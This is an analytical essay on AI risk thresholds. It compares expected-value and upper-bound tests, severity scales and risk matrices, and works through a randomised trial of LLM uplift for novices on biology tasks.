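Updating on new evidence can cause a similar error. Suppose an analyst starts with the worst-case distribution above, in which the failure probability is 0.001 with 99 percent probability and 1 otherwise. A single successful trial rules out a system that always fails, so the mean drops from 0.011 to 0.001, which is far too much reassurance from one trial. If the analyst had put the 1 percent doubt on a failure probability of 0.5 instead, the mean after the trial would be about 0.0035. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments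 Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) avoids this error by updating every prior that fits the expert's partial beliefs before selecting the worst result.

### What a confidence level implies about losses

Suppose releasing an intolerable model costs L and withholding a tolerable one costs B. Correct decisions cost nothing. If q is the probability that the model's risk is at or above the limit, then

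expected loss from releasing = q × L

expected loss from withholding = (1 − q) × B

Releasing is better if the first is smaller, which means that

q < B / (L + B)

If the upper bound comes from a credible interval, a model passes a 95 percent upper-bound test when q is below 5 percent. (A confidence interval does not give a value for q.) The test is therefore the right rule if B / (L + B) is 1/20, that is, if L is 19 times B. Finkel gave the same ratio for the 95th percentile.

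The same calculation works for other confidence levels. A 90 percent bound is right if releasing an intolerable model is 9 times as bad as withholding a tolerable one, and a 99 percent bound is right if it is 99 times as bad.

Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between these two errors as one of the main choices in setting a risk threshold. They recommend a larger safety margin when the harm is more consequential and less reversible. In the formula, such harm increases L relative to B, which raises the confidence level. A regulator might use an 80 percent bound for small frauds, where L is perhaps 4 times B, and a 99.9 percent bound for biological weapons, where L might be 999 times B.

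The derivation assumes that L is fixed, so with a limit of 10 deaths a year, releasing a model that causes 11 would be just as bad as releasing one that causes 1,000. This is reasonable if the main loss is a broken promise or a revoked licence, but not if the main loss is the deaths.

Suppose instead that the loss grows in proportion to the harm, and that the limit T is the number of deaths a year at which a model's harm equals its benefits. Releasing a model that causes r deaths a year then does a net harm of r − T, measured in deaths. The expected net harm is the mean of r, minus T, so releasing the model is better if the mean is below T, which is the expected-value test.

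In the example with a 4 percent chance of 1,000 deaths a year, the two assumptions lead to opposite decisions:

| | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed losses, L = 19B | 0.04 × 19B = 0.76B | 0.96 × B = 0.96B | Release |
| Loss in proportion to harm, T = 10 | 0.04 × 990 = 39.6 | 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 | Withhold |

For a limit on deaths, the proportional assumption is much closer to the truth, though it could still be too lenient for a regulator who is especially averse to large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit that allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths but only 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so the permitted probability falls by a factor of 10,000 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 100. Changing the confidence level of a single test would not make the limit disproportionately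 stricter for larger accidents in this way.

### Requiring both tests

A regulator who is unsure which account of the losses is right could require a model to pass both tests. All three models in the examples would then fail.

Requiring both tests is attractive because each catches risks the other can miss. The mean includes disasters beyond the 95th percentile, which the upper bound leaves out. The upper bound stops a developer from passing with a low average when there is a substantial chance that the true risk is over the limit. When harm can't be negative, adding the upper-bound test to the mean test makes the rule at most 20 times stricter, or at most 3.9 times if the risk is lognormal.

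Requiring models to pass both tests also has drawbacks. More models with tolerable risk will fail, and a remote scenario with an invented probability can still determine the result through its effect on expected harm. The rule works best for risks whose largest plausible harm is reasonably well known. For other risks, the regulator may still have to decide whether to trust the estimated tail of the distribution.

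### The cautious best estimate

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has used an intermediate approach for housing and other developments near dangerous industrial sites. *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT* (Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, 1992) called it a "cautious best estimate". Analysts used realistic assumptions where they could, but preferred to overestimate somewhat where an assumption was hard to justify. The degree of caution was a matter of expert judgement.

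The method builds caution into the inputs and gives a single figure, so HSE did not need a full probability distribution, which would have been difficult to produce at the time. Published failure rates for some equipment varied by a factor of ten or more, and Nussey and colleagues wrote that Monte Carlo simulation could require considerable computing power. The caution also helped offset causes of accidents that the analysts could not quantify, such as grossly abnormal human behaviour. For nuclear power stations, HSE had concluded that such causes might raise the likely risk up to tenfold.

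HSE still describes its planning assumptions as cautious but not pessimistic. For example, it considers the maximum quantity of a hazardous substance that a site may store, rather than the quantity present on a typical day. It maps the yearly chance that a person nearby would receive a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed and kill about 1 percent of them. In the inner zone, where the chance is above 10 in a million, HSE advises against ordinary housing. It advises against large hospitals even in the outer zone, where the chance can be as low as 0.3 in a million.

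An AI developer could copy this method when it has no credible distribution for a risk, but the result would have no known confidence level. Cautious inputs can compound, as they did in EPA's cancer estimates. The added caution might also be too small when the uncertainty is large. For a lognormal risk with a sigma of 2, the mean is about 7 times the median, so multiplying the median by ten covers the mean. With a sigma of 4, the mean is about 3,000 times the median. A tenfold increase would give the second model in the table a cautious best estimate of 0.1 deaths a year. That is well below the limit of 10, but the model's mean is 30.

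HSE also makes these judgements as an outside body, whereas a developer would have an incentive to be cautious only where caution would not change the verdict.

### Limits on the worst tail

Financial analysts often report value at risk, a percentile of the distribution of losses. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies a version of it to AI. In one example, the paper simulates yearly losses from corrupted training data 1,000 times and takes the 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of an interval. This works for a business risk with a known range of losses, but the upper end, like any percentile, doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it could be.

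Expected shortfall averages the worst outcomes, so it counts losses that the upper bound misses. In the two-outcome example, the worst 5 percent consists of a 4 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 percent chance of none, so its mean is 800 deaths. For the lognormal models, the means of the worst 5 percent are about 0.94 (σ = 2) and 590 (σ = 4).

All three figures are far above the limits in the examples. The mean of the worst 5 percent is always at least as high as both the overall mean and the 95th percentile, so a model that meets a limit on this mean also passes the other two tests at the same limit. A regulator who found this too strict could set a higher limit for the mean of the worst 5 percent. But when nearly all the expected harm is in the worst 5 percent, their mean is nearly 20 times the overall mean, so a limit of 200 on it would be almost the same rule as a limit of 10 on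 the overall mean.

Expected shortfall is therefore a useful alternative when the uncertainty is moderate. For the model with a sigma of 2, about a third of the expected harm lies outside the tail, so expected shortfall and expected harm measure partly different things. Expected shortfall helps little with the most uncertain catastrophes, where a regulator most needs help choosing between the tests.

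### Paying for more evidence

A developer can do more research before deciding whether to release a model or withhold it. A study is worth at most the expected loss from the better of two immediate choices, releasing the model now or withholding it now, because a perfect study would remove that loss.

With fixed losses and L = 19B, releasing the model is the better immediate choice in the two-outcome example, with an expected loss of 0.76B. A perfect study would therefore be worth up to 0.76B. If the probability of disaster were only 0.1 percent, the study would be worth at most 0.019B. The study is most valuable when the probability is exactly 5 percent, the threshold at which the better immediate choice changes.

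Raman and colleagues advise enlarging the sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. That is sensible for a trial, but in the two-outcome example the 95 percent bound is zero, so a developer who looked only at that bound might conclude that no more research was needed. If losses are proportional to harm, it is better to withhold the model for now, and a perfect study would be worth as much as preventing up to 9.6 deaths a year, because it would probably show that the model was safe to release.

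A disagreement between the tests therefore suggests that research could change the decision. A wide interval alone is weaker evidence of this. If the limit for the lognormal model with a sigma of 2 were 10 instead of 0.1, the model's 95th percentile would still be more than 700 times its 5th, but both the mean and the upper bound would be far below the limit. Narrowing the interval would then probably not change the decision.

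*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and decide where further evaluations would have the greatest impact. The largest source of uncertainty is not always the most useful one to evaluate. The number of attackers might be the most uncertain input, but if no plausible number would change the verdict, the developer would do better to study something else.

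Some kinds of testing can quickly remove a dangerous tail. The earlier expert, who is 99 percent confident that a failure probability is 0.001 but thinks it might be 0.1, has a mean estimate of 0.002. After 50 successful trials, the mean falls to almost exactly 0.001, because a system that fails one time in ten would be very unlikely to pass them all. Without any prior belief, the rule of three requires about 3,000 successful trials to establish a bound of 0.001. The quick result depends on the expert being right that the failure probability cannot lie between 0.001 and 0.1.

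Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a cautious provisional rating, then improving the rating after a period of successful operation. An AI developer could similarly start with a small group of vetted users. The risk during this period counts towards the total. The approach works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, and the developer would learn little about misuse by people outside the group.

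## Harm severity scales and what they can calibrate

An analyst can calculate a single figure for expected harm only if every kind of harm is measured in the same unit. Suppose an AI model creates a 5 percent chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 20 percent chance of a fraud that costs $50 million. The expected harm is half a death plus $10 million. A developer can compare the deaths and the dollars with separate limits, but can't compare the total with a single limit until someone decides how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death.

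An upper bound on the outcome requires a little less, because the analyst has to order the possible outcomes from mildest to worst but doesn't have to say how much worse each one is than the last. Someone must still decide, for example, whether ten deaths are worse than a $50 million fraud.

A severity scale lets developers make these decisions in advance. Raman and colleagues write that such scales can help to calibrate uncertainties, which could mean that assessors will use words like "severe" in the same way, that different kinds of harm will become comparable, or that risk estimates will become less uncertain. A good scale can give "severe" a shared meaning. It makes different kinds of harm comparable only through a value judgement about how bad each one is, and it contains no information about how likely each one is.

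### Three scales

Raman and colleagues recommend, as a model, severity tables based on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described by Hoffmann and Frase in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Analysts using this approach sort reported AI incidents by type of risk, then classify the harm as tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as a loss of privacy. The scale is generally logarithmic, so each level covers harms several times greater than the one before. Raman and colleagues think this could help set uniform standards across many types of risk, although they would also accept separate scales for particular sectors.

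*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds a severity scale into a complete method for assessing the risks of an AI system. Assessors work through a list of the system's features, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and a list of the parts of society it could damage. They write scenarios that trace the steps from a feature to a harm. They assign each scenario one of six Harm Severity Levels and one of nine Likelihood Levels, and a spreadsheet converts the pair into a Risk Level from 0 to 9.

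The severity levels start at these figures (the last column is a calculation from the other two):

| Harm Severity Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
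| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The boundaries between levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, and rounding the results. The first product, 21 × 34, is 714. Multiplying that by 55 gives about 40,000, and then by 89 gives about 3.5 million. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows this quickly because AI harms can cascade through society. The levels get wider as the harm increases. The deadliest event at level 2 kills about 35 times as many people as the least deadly, but at level 5 the ratio is more than 140.

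Likelihood levels 1 to 8 each cover a factor of ten, from 1 in 100 million at the bottom of level 1 to certainty at the top of level 8. They apply to a stated period, such as one or five years. Level 0 is for probabilities below one in a trillion, so those between one in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no level.

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale that they adapted from CSET's framework and from scales by Simon Mylius. It covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and civil rights. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

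| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
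| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse |

### Agreeing on what the words mean

Two assessors might both expect a cyber-attack to kill 500 people, but one calls it "severe" and the other "catastrophic". They disagree only about words, and a scale with numerical anchors removes that disagreement, which helps a developer who has to combine reports from many people. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale by having six experts talk through their reasoning as they used it, then changed some of the thresholds in response.

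The catastrophic level shows how difficult it is to choose anchors. It originally began at a financial loss of $10 billion, but the pilot showed that this was too low, since some existing risks cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore falls between the two levels, and two careful assessors could reasonably assign it to different ones.

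Anchors also have to be correct. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the Likelihood Levels with everyday examples, some of which are at the wrong level. They put the probability of a straight flush in poker between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that of four of a kind between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. In a five-card deal, the probability is about 1 in 72,000 for a straight flush and 1 in 4,165 for four of a kind, so the two examples are swapped. They put rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but its probability is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who used the dice example to judge an equally rare disaster would choose a likelihood two levels too high.

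Even correct anchors do not guarantee agreement, because assessors may disagree about the facts. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings because their information is incomplete. Assessors who rate future events have even less information than curators who rate past ones.

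### Putting a price on different harms

A scale that places a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level implies an exchange rate between them. Wisakanto and colleagues started with deaths and translated them into other harms. At most levels their rate is $10 million per death, similar to the figures US agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. Those figures come largely from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. Applying them to an event that kills millions requires a further judgement.

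The $1 million rate at level 4 is probably a misprint. At $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths would correspond to $400 billion, not $40 billion. The scale's unemployment anchors suggest that the error is in the dollar figure rather than the death count, because at each of the first four levels about 300 people lose work for a year or more for every death. Wisakanto and colleagues also give Hurricane Katrina as an example of level 3, but it caused more than $100 billion of damage, which would put it at level 4 if the printed figure were correct.

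A purely financial loss of $100 billion is at level 4 in the printed table but would be at level 3 with the likely correction. If its probability were between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the correction would reduce its Risk Level from 4 to 2.

The unemployment anchor at level 5 is also wrong. It is 15,000 people, far below the 12 million at level 4, but following the earlier pattern it would be about a billion. The rate of $0.8 million per death at level 6 may be deliberate, because at $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5,000 trillion. That is roughly 40 times the world's yearly economic output, and no event could destroy that much property.

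The rates would still be value judgements without the misprints. Taken together, the anchors imply that a person out of work for a year or more counts for about $33,000, or one three-hundredth of a death. Wisakanto and colleagues give Brexit and the Iraq War as examples of level 4. Someone could defend placing the two at the same level, but no measurement could show that this was correct.

Saeri and colleagues use a different exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Their catastrophic level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The other scale's usual rate is 100 times higher, at $10 million per death, so a $100 billion loss is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths.

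This makes it hard to convert the study's results into expected harm. If every catastrophe killed exactly 1 million people, the experts' 21.5 percent probability for dangerous AI capabilities would mean 215,000 expected deaths. If every catastrophe instead caused a $100 billion loss and no deaths, the expected loss would be $21.5 billion, equivalent to 2,150 deaths at $10 million each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10 percent line they use for comparison.

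Averaging the level numbers doesn't solve the problem. A risk certain to cause level 3 harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. The first would cause at most 99 casualties, but the second could have an expected toll of more than 500,000 deaths. In the study, competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing each other) and dangerous capabilities both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the probability of catastrophe was 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities.

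A scale also may not add up different harms from a single event. For example, an attack might kill 600 people and do $6 billion of damage. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, each harm by itself is at level 2. At $10 million per death, the damage is equivalent to another 600 deaths, and the combined total of 1,200 is at level 3. An assessor who classifies each harm separately and takes the higher level would put the attack at level 2.

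### Rights and democratic harms

Exchange rates are hardest to defend for harms that have no natural unit. The Delphi scale puts systematic voter suppression at the same level as a $1 million loss, and an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million loss. Few people would accept $1 million as a fair price for a country's voting rights. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at which their top level begins.

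They say in their defence that they needed some common scale to compare 24 kinds of risk. Leaving out democratic harms would also have been a value judgement, since it would have given those harms no weight. They think a separate Delphi study could build agreement on better anchors. It might produce a more widely acceptable exchange rate, although it would still measure what people value.

None of the study's ten areas covers harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers told experts who rated that risk to adapt the column on human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned against treating the low ratings as evidence that the risk is unimportant.

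Raman and colleagues note that people's tolerance for risk may change if they measure harm by quality of life instead of deaths. They also point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. A dollar anchor gives a $1 billion loss the same weight in both places.

Vei and colleagues propose ranking harms without assigning numerical values. They take incidents from a public repository, rank the harms by severity using human annotators' judgements, and measure how concentrated each category of harm is at particular levels. In their tests, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the order of the categories stayed stable when they changed the number of annotations.

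This avoids an arbitrary price for voting rights and may help a regulator choose priorities. But a ranking can't show whether a 1 percent chance of the worst harm is better or worse than a 50 percent chance of the next one down, so it can't support an expected-value test. An upper-bound test could use a ranking, because a percentile depends only on order. On the Delphi scale, for instance, a rule that the 95th percentile of the outcome must be below "catastrophic" means that catastrophe must have a probability of less than 5 percent.

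A regulator can also set a separate limit for each type of harm. A model might then have to meet one limit on expected deaths, another on financial losses and a written standard on civil rights. The pass or fail decision would not need an exchange rate between harms. The regulator would still make value judgements when choosing how strict each limit should be, and a developer with a fixed safety budget would still have to decide which harm to reduce first.

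### Why bands do not reduce uncertainty

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. A severity scale describes only how bad an event would be, so it can't produce this kind of calibration. Two assessors can agree that more than a million deaths would be catastrophic, while one puts the probability of that outcome at 1 percent and the other at 40 percent.

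The experts in the Delphi study used the same detailed anchors but still disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe. They might have disagreed even more without the scale, because some early differences in such exercises come from misunderstood definitions. Removing those differences makes the answers easier to interpret but adds no evidence about how AI will affect the world.

Likelihood Levels do address probability, but assigning an estimate to a level makes it less precise. Take a scenario at Likelihood Level 5 and Harm Severity Level 5. Its probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it would kill between 3.5 million and 500 million people. The expected number of deaths is therefore between

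3.5 million / 10,000 = 350

and

500 million / 1,000 = 500,000

The top of this range is more than 1,400 times the bottom. If the assessor's best estimates were a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a toll of 20 million deaths, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths, but someone who sees only the two levels can't recover that figure.

The range can grow further when assessors divide a scenario into steps, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. In their simplest example, the probability of harm is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. If the assessor knows each of these only to within a factor of ten, the product could span a factor of 1,000, or three Likelihood Levels. Dividing the scenario may still produce a better estimate, because testers can provide evidence about particular steps, such as how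 often a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a safety filter.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that fairly broad bands save assessors from working out their own uncertainty for every estimate and help to avoid false precision about unprecedented events. That is a sensible way to express uncertainty. Raman and colleagues make the stronger claim that such methods are a way to calibrate uncertainty, though they qualify this in a footnote, saying that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't sufficiently address the uncertainties in its own processes.

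### How each test reads a cell

With a limit below 350 expected deaths, the model in this scenario would fail both the expected-value test and the upper-bound test wherever the true values lay within the two bands. It would pass both with a limit above 500,000. For limits between those figures, the analyst has to decide how to spread the probability within each band, because the levels don't determine this.

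One option is to give every value in the band equal weight. Another is to give equal weight to equal ratios, so that a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 is as plausible as one between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,500. If likelihood and severity are independent, the results are:

| Assumption within each band | Mean expected deaths | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to equal ratios | 39,000 | 172,000 |
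| Equal weight to every value | 138,000 | 358,000 |

With a limit of 50,000, the model would pass the expected-value test under the first assumption and fail it under the second. It would fail the upper-bound test under both. (No regulator would choose such a high limit, but the same problem arises in cells with smaller numbers.)

An analyst might instead use the top corner of the cell, 500,000, as the upper bound. This is the highest probability multiplied by the highest death toll, so it is well above either 95th percentile. It is a true upper bound only if the assessors chose the right bands. If they are 80 percent sure of each band, and the two judgements are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that both are right.

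Wisakanto and colleagues add caution in other ways. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest well-justified estimate. The summary report shows the highest Risk Level among the scenarios, so a long list of minor scenarios doesn't hide a serious one. But like HSE's cautious best estimate, the result has no known confidence level.

Reporting the maximum can also understate total expected harm. Ten separate scenarios with 1,000 expected deaths each add up to 10,000 expected deaths, but if all ten have the same Risk Level, the maximum is the same as for a single scenario. The method produces a table that counts the scenarios in each cell, so a reader can see that there are ten. To apply the expected-value test, the reader would still need to estimate each scenario's expected harm and add the results.

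### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that converts a likelihood level and a severity level into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued on mathematical grounds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

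The matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues has both problems. Each of these combinations has a Risk Level of 6:

| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 700 to 40,000 | 7 to 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 million to 500 million | 350 to 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 500 million to 8 billion | 5 to 800 |

Two risks at level 6 could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000. Risk Levels can also rank two risks in the opposite order from their expected deaths. A 1 in 90 chance of killing two people has a Risk Level of 4 and an expected toll of about 0.02 deaths. A 1 in 11,000 chance of killing 33,000 people has a Risk Level of only 3, but an expected toll of 3 deaths, 135 times as many.

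Cox found that risk matrices perform especially badly when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events tend to be the rarest. In such cases, they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many hazards follow this pattern, including cyber-attacks, where petty fraud is much more common than national disasters.

He also argued that organisations can't use the categories to allocate resources effectively. For example, a safeguard might reduce the probability of an event that would kill 440 million people from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 11,000. Expected deaths would fall from 400,000 to 40,000, but the Risk Level would stay at 6, so a manager who looked only at the level would see no benefit.

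A regulator who is especially averse to large disasters may want a matrix to give a remote threat to humanity a higher level than a more probable accident with greater expected harm. That preference would justify some of the apparent errors, but not the reversed ranking above, where the smaller accident has the higher level.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They prefer rough answers about a wide range of risks to precise answers about a few, since a precise study of the wrong risk is of little use. They require assessors to record the scenario, evidence and assumptions behind each level, and they say that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. They argue that a rough estimate is often enough to show that a catastrophic risk deserves attention. The cell with 350 to 500,000 expected deaths supports this argument, because even 350 expected deaths would exceed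 almost any limit.

This is a good reason to use a matrix to decide which scenarios to study first. It is a weaker reason to use one to decide whether a model is under a limit, because the developer usually has more information than the levels preserve. An assessor who thinks a probability is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 can write down that range, even though it crosses the boundary between two levels. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) makes the related proposal of replacing the cells with a diagram that has continuous scales for probability and consequence. On such a diagram, the safeguard that cut expected deaths from 400,000 to 40,000 would appear as a tenfold reduction in risk.

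## A worked case: an uplift trial set against a threshold

A randomised trial measures uplift directly, so an assessor doesn't have to guess which band it belongs in. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial was a harmless one.)

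Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of a core sequence of three tasks as its main outcome. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

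Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −9.9 to 6.9.

With only nine successes, the interval depends on the method used to calculate it. The simple standard-error formula gives −8.8 to 6.1 points, but it is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which works better with low counts but is still an approximation. A more cautious method is to calculate an exact 97.5 percent interval for each group and take the smallest and largest differences those intervals allow. This guarantees at least 95 percent coverage and gives a range of about −15 to 12 points.

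The expected-value test also needs a prior. If an analyst initially treats every success rate as equally likely in both groups, the mean uplift is again −1.4 points.

### The 25-point threshold

Raman and colleagues offer an illustrative threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an adversary's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They set this limit at a "substantial" level of help to leave a safety margin below what they consider severe.

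If the core sequence is used as a proxy for an attack stage, the models pass both tests easily. The mean is −1.4 points, and the upper end of the interval is 6.9, or 12 by the most cautious calculation.

But the threshold applies to any relevant stage, and the result is less clear for one individual task, cell culture. With AI, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without it. The uplift was 13.6 points, with an interval of −1.8 to 28.1. If a regulator counted cell culture as a stage, the models would pass the expected-value test and fail the upper-bound test. The upper bounds for the other four tasks were all below 18 points.

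Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the uplift in cell culture was 17.2 points, with an upper bound of 31.8. An evaluator concerned about determined attackers might prefer this figure, since such attackers are unlikely to skip sessions. However, leaving out people who stopped attending can bias the comparison if AI affected who stayed.

An absolute limit of 25 percentage points is also lenient when few people succeed without AI. A model could quadruple the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 26 percent and still be under the limit.

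### A 5-point limit

Suppose a more cautious regulator sets the limit for the core sequence at 5 points. The models still pass the expected-value test, because −1.4 is below 5, but now fail the upper-bound test, because 6.9 is above 5.

The result also depends on the confidence level. A one-sided 95 percent upper bound, calculated by the same method, is about 5.4 points, so the models would still fail. A one-sided 90 percent bound is about 3.7 points, so they would pass.

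Under the same prior, the probability that the true uplift exceeds 5 points is about 6 percent. If the losses from a wrong decision are fixed, withholding the models is better only if releasing an intolerable model is more than about 16 times as bad as withholding a tolerable one. Many regulators would probably accept a higher ratio for biological weapons. They might also reject the prior, which treats success rates of 5 percent and 90 percent for novices as equally plausible.

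### Limits on the ratio

A regulator could instead limit the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. Hong and colleagues observed a ratio of 0.79 for the core sequence, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

They also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results. The model pools information across the tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.42 on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence, since they measure different things.)

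The table shows the verdicts under three illustrative limits:

| Limit on the ratio | Typical task (mean 1.42, upper end 2.62) | Core sequence (observed ratio 0.79, upper end 2.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Fails both tests | Passes on the central estimate, fails on the upper end |
| 2 | Passes the expected-value test, fails the upper-bound test | Passes on the central estimate, fails on the upper end |
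| 3 | Passes both tests | Passes both tests |

At a limit of 1.2, the central estimate fails in the pooled column but passes in the core-sequence column. The observed ratio for the core sequence is not strictly the mean of a probability distribution, but the mean under the earlier prior would be about 0.97, which also passes. A developer who could choose between the columns after the trial would have an incentive to report the core sequence. Someone who wanted the trial to fail could point out that nine successes are very few and that the pooled analysis uses more of the data.

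There are good arguments for either figure. Hong and colleagues chose the core sequence in advance, which protects it from selective reporting. The pooled estimate is more precise, but they decided on that analysis afterwards, and it describes a hypothetical new task. Help on a typical task may compound over a sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.9. But the same Bayesian model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the actual core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, partly because AI did not seem to help with one of its tasks.

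Ratios have the opposite weakness from differences. If 0.1 percent of people succeed without AI and 0.3 percent succeed with it, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. In cell culture, where 55.3 percent succeeded without AI, even a model that made everyone succeed would produce a ratio of only 1.8, which is below a limit of 2. A regulator therefore needs to choose the scale and the limit together, preferably after finding out how many people succeed without AI.

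### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Hong and colleagues tested whether the success rate was higher with AI and got a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that AI helped with the core sequence, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be consistent with an uplift above the limit, as in the earlier example of an interval from −4 to 12 points. The evidence that uplift is low comes from the upper end of the interval, which is 6.9 points in this trial.

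Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a large benefit. They expected 18.8 percent of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected. At the observed success rate of 6.6 percent without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12.3 percent. It would therefore miss this increase nearly two times out of three, even though the increase exceeds the 5-point limit.

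Other results suggested a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In another Bayesian analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. These analyses were exploratory, but they make it harder to read the main result as proof that the models were useless to novices.

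### How large a trial would need to be

A developer who wants to show that uplift is below a limit can calculate the sample size from that limit. If AI has no true effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the limit on uplift. The figure of 1.96 comes from the two-sided 95 percent interval. The 0.84 gives the developer an 80 percent chance of passing, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its middle.

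For a success rate of 6 percent and a limit of 5 points, this is

2 × 0.06 × 0.94 × 7.84 / 0.0025 = 354

or about 700 people in total, more than four times as many as in the actual trial. With groups of about 77 people, a model with no effect would have only about a one in four chance of passing.

| Assumptions, with a 5-point limit and a 6 percent baseline | People per group |
|---|---|
| No true effect, 80 percent chance of passing | 350 |
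| The same, but with a one-sided 95 percent bound | 280 |
| No true effect, 90 percent chance of passing | 470 |
| True uplift of 2 points, 80 percent chance of passing | 1,130 |

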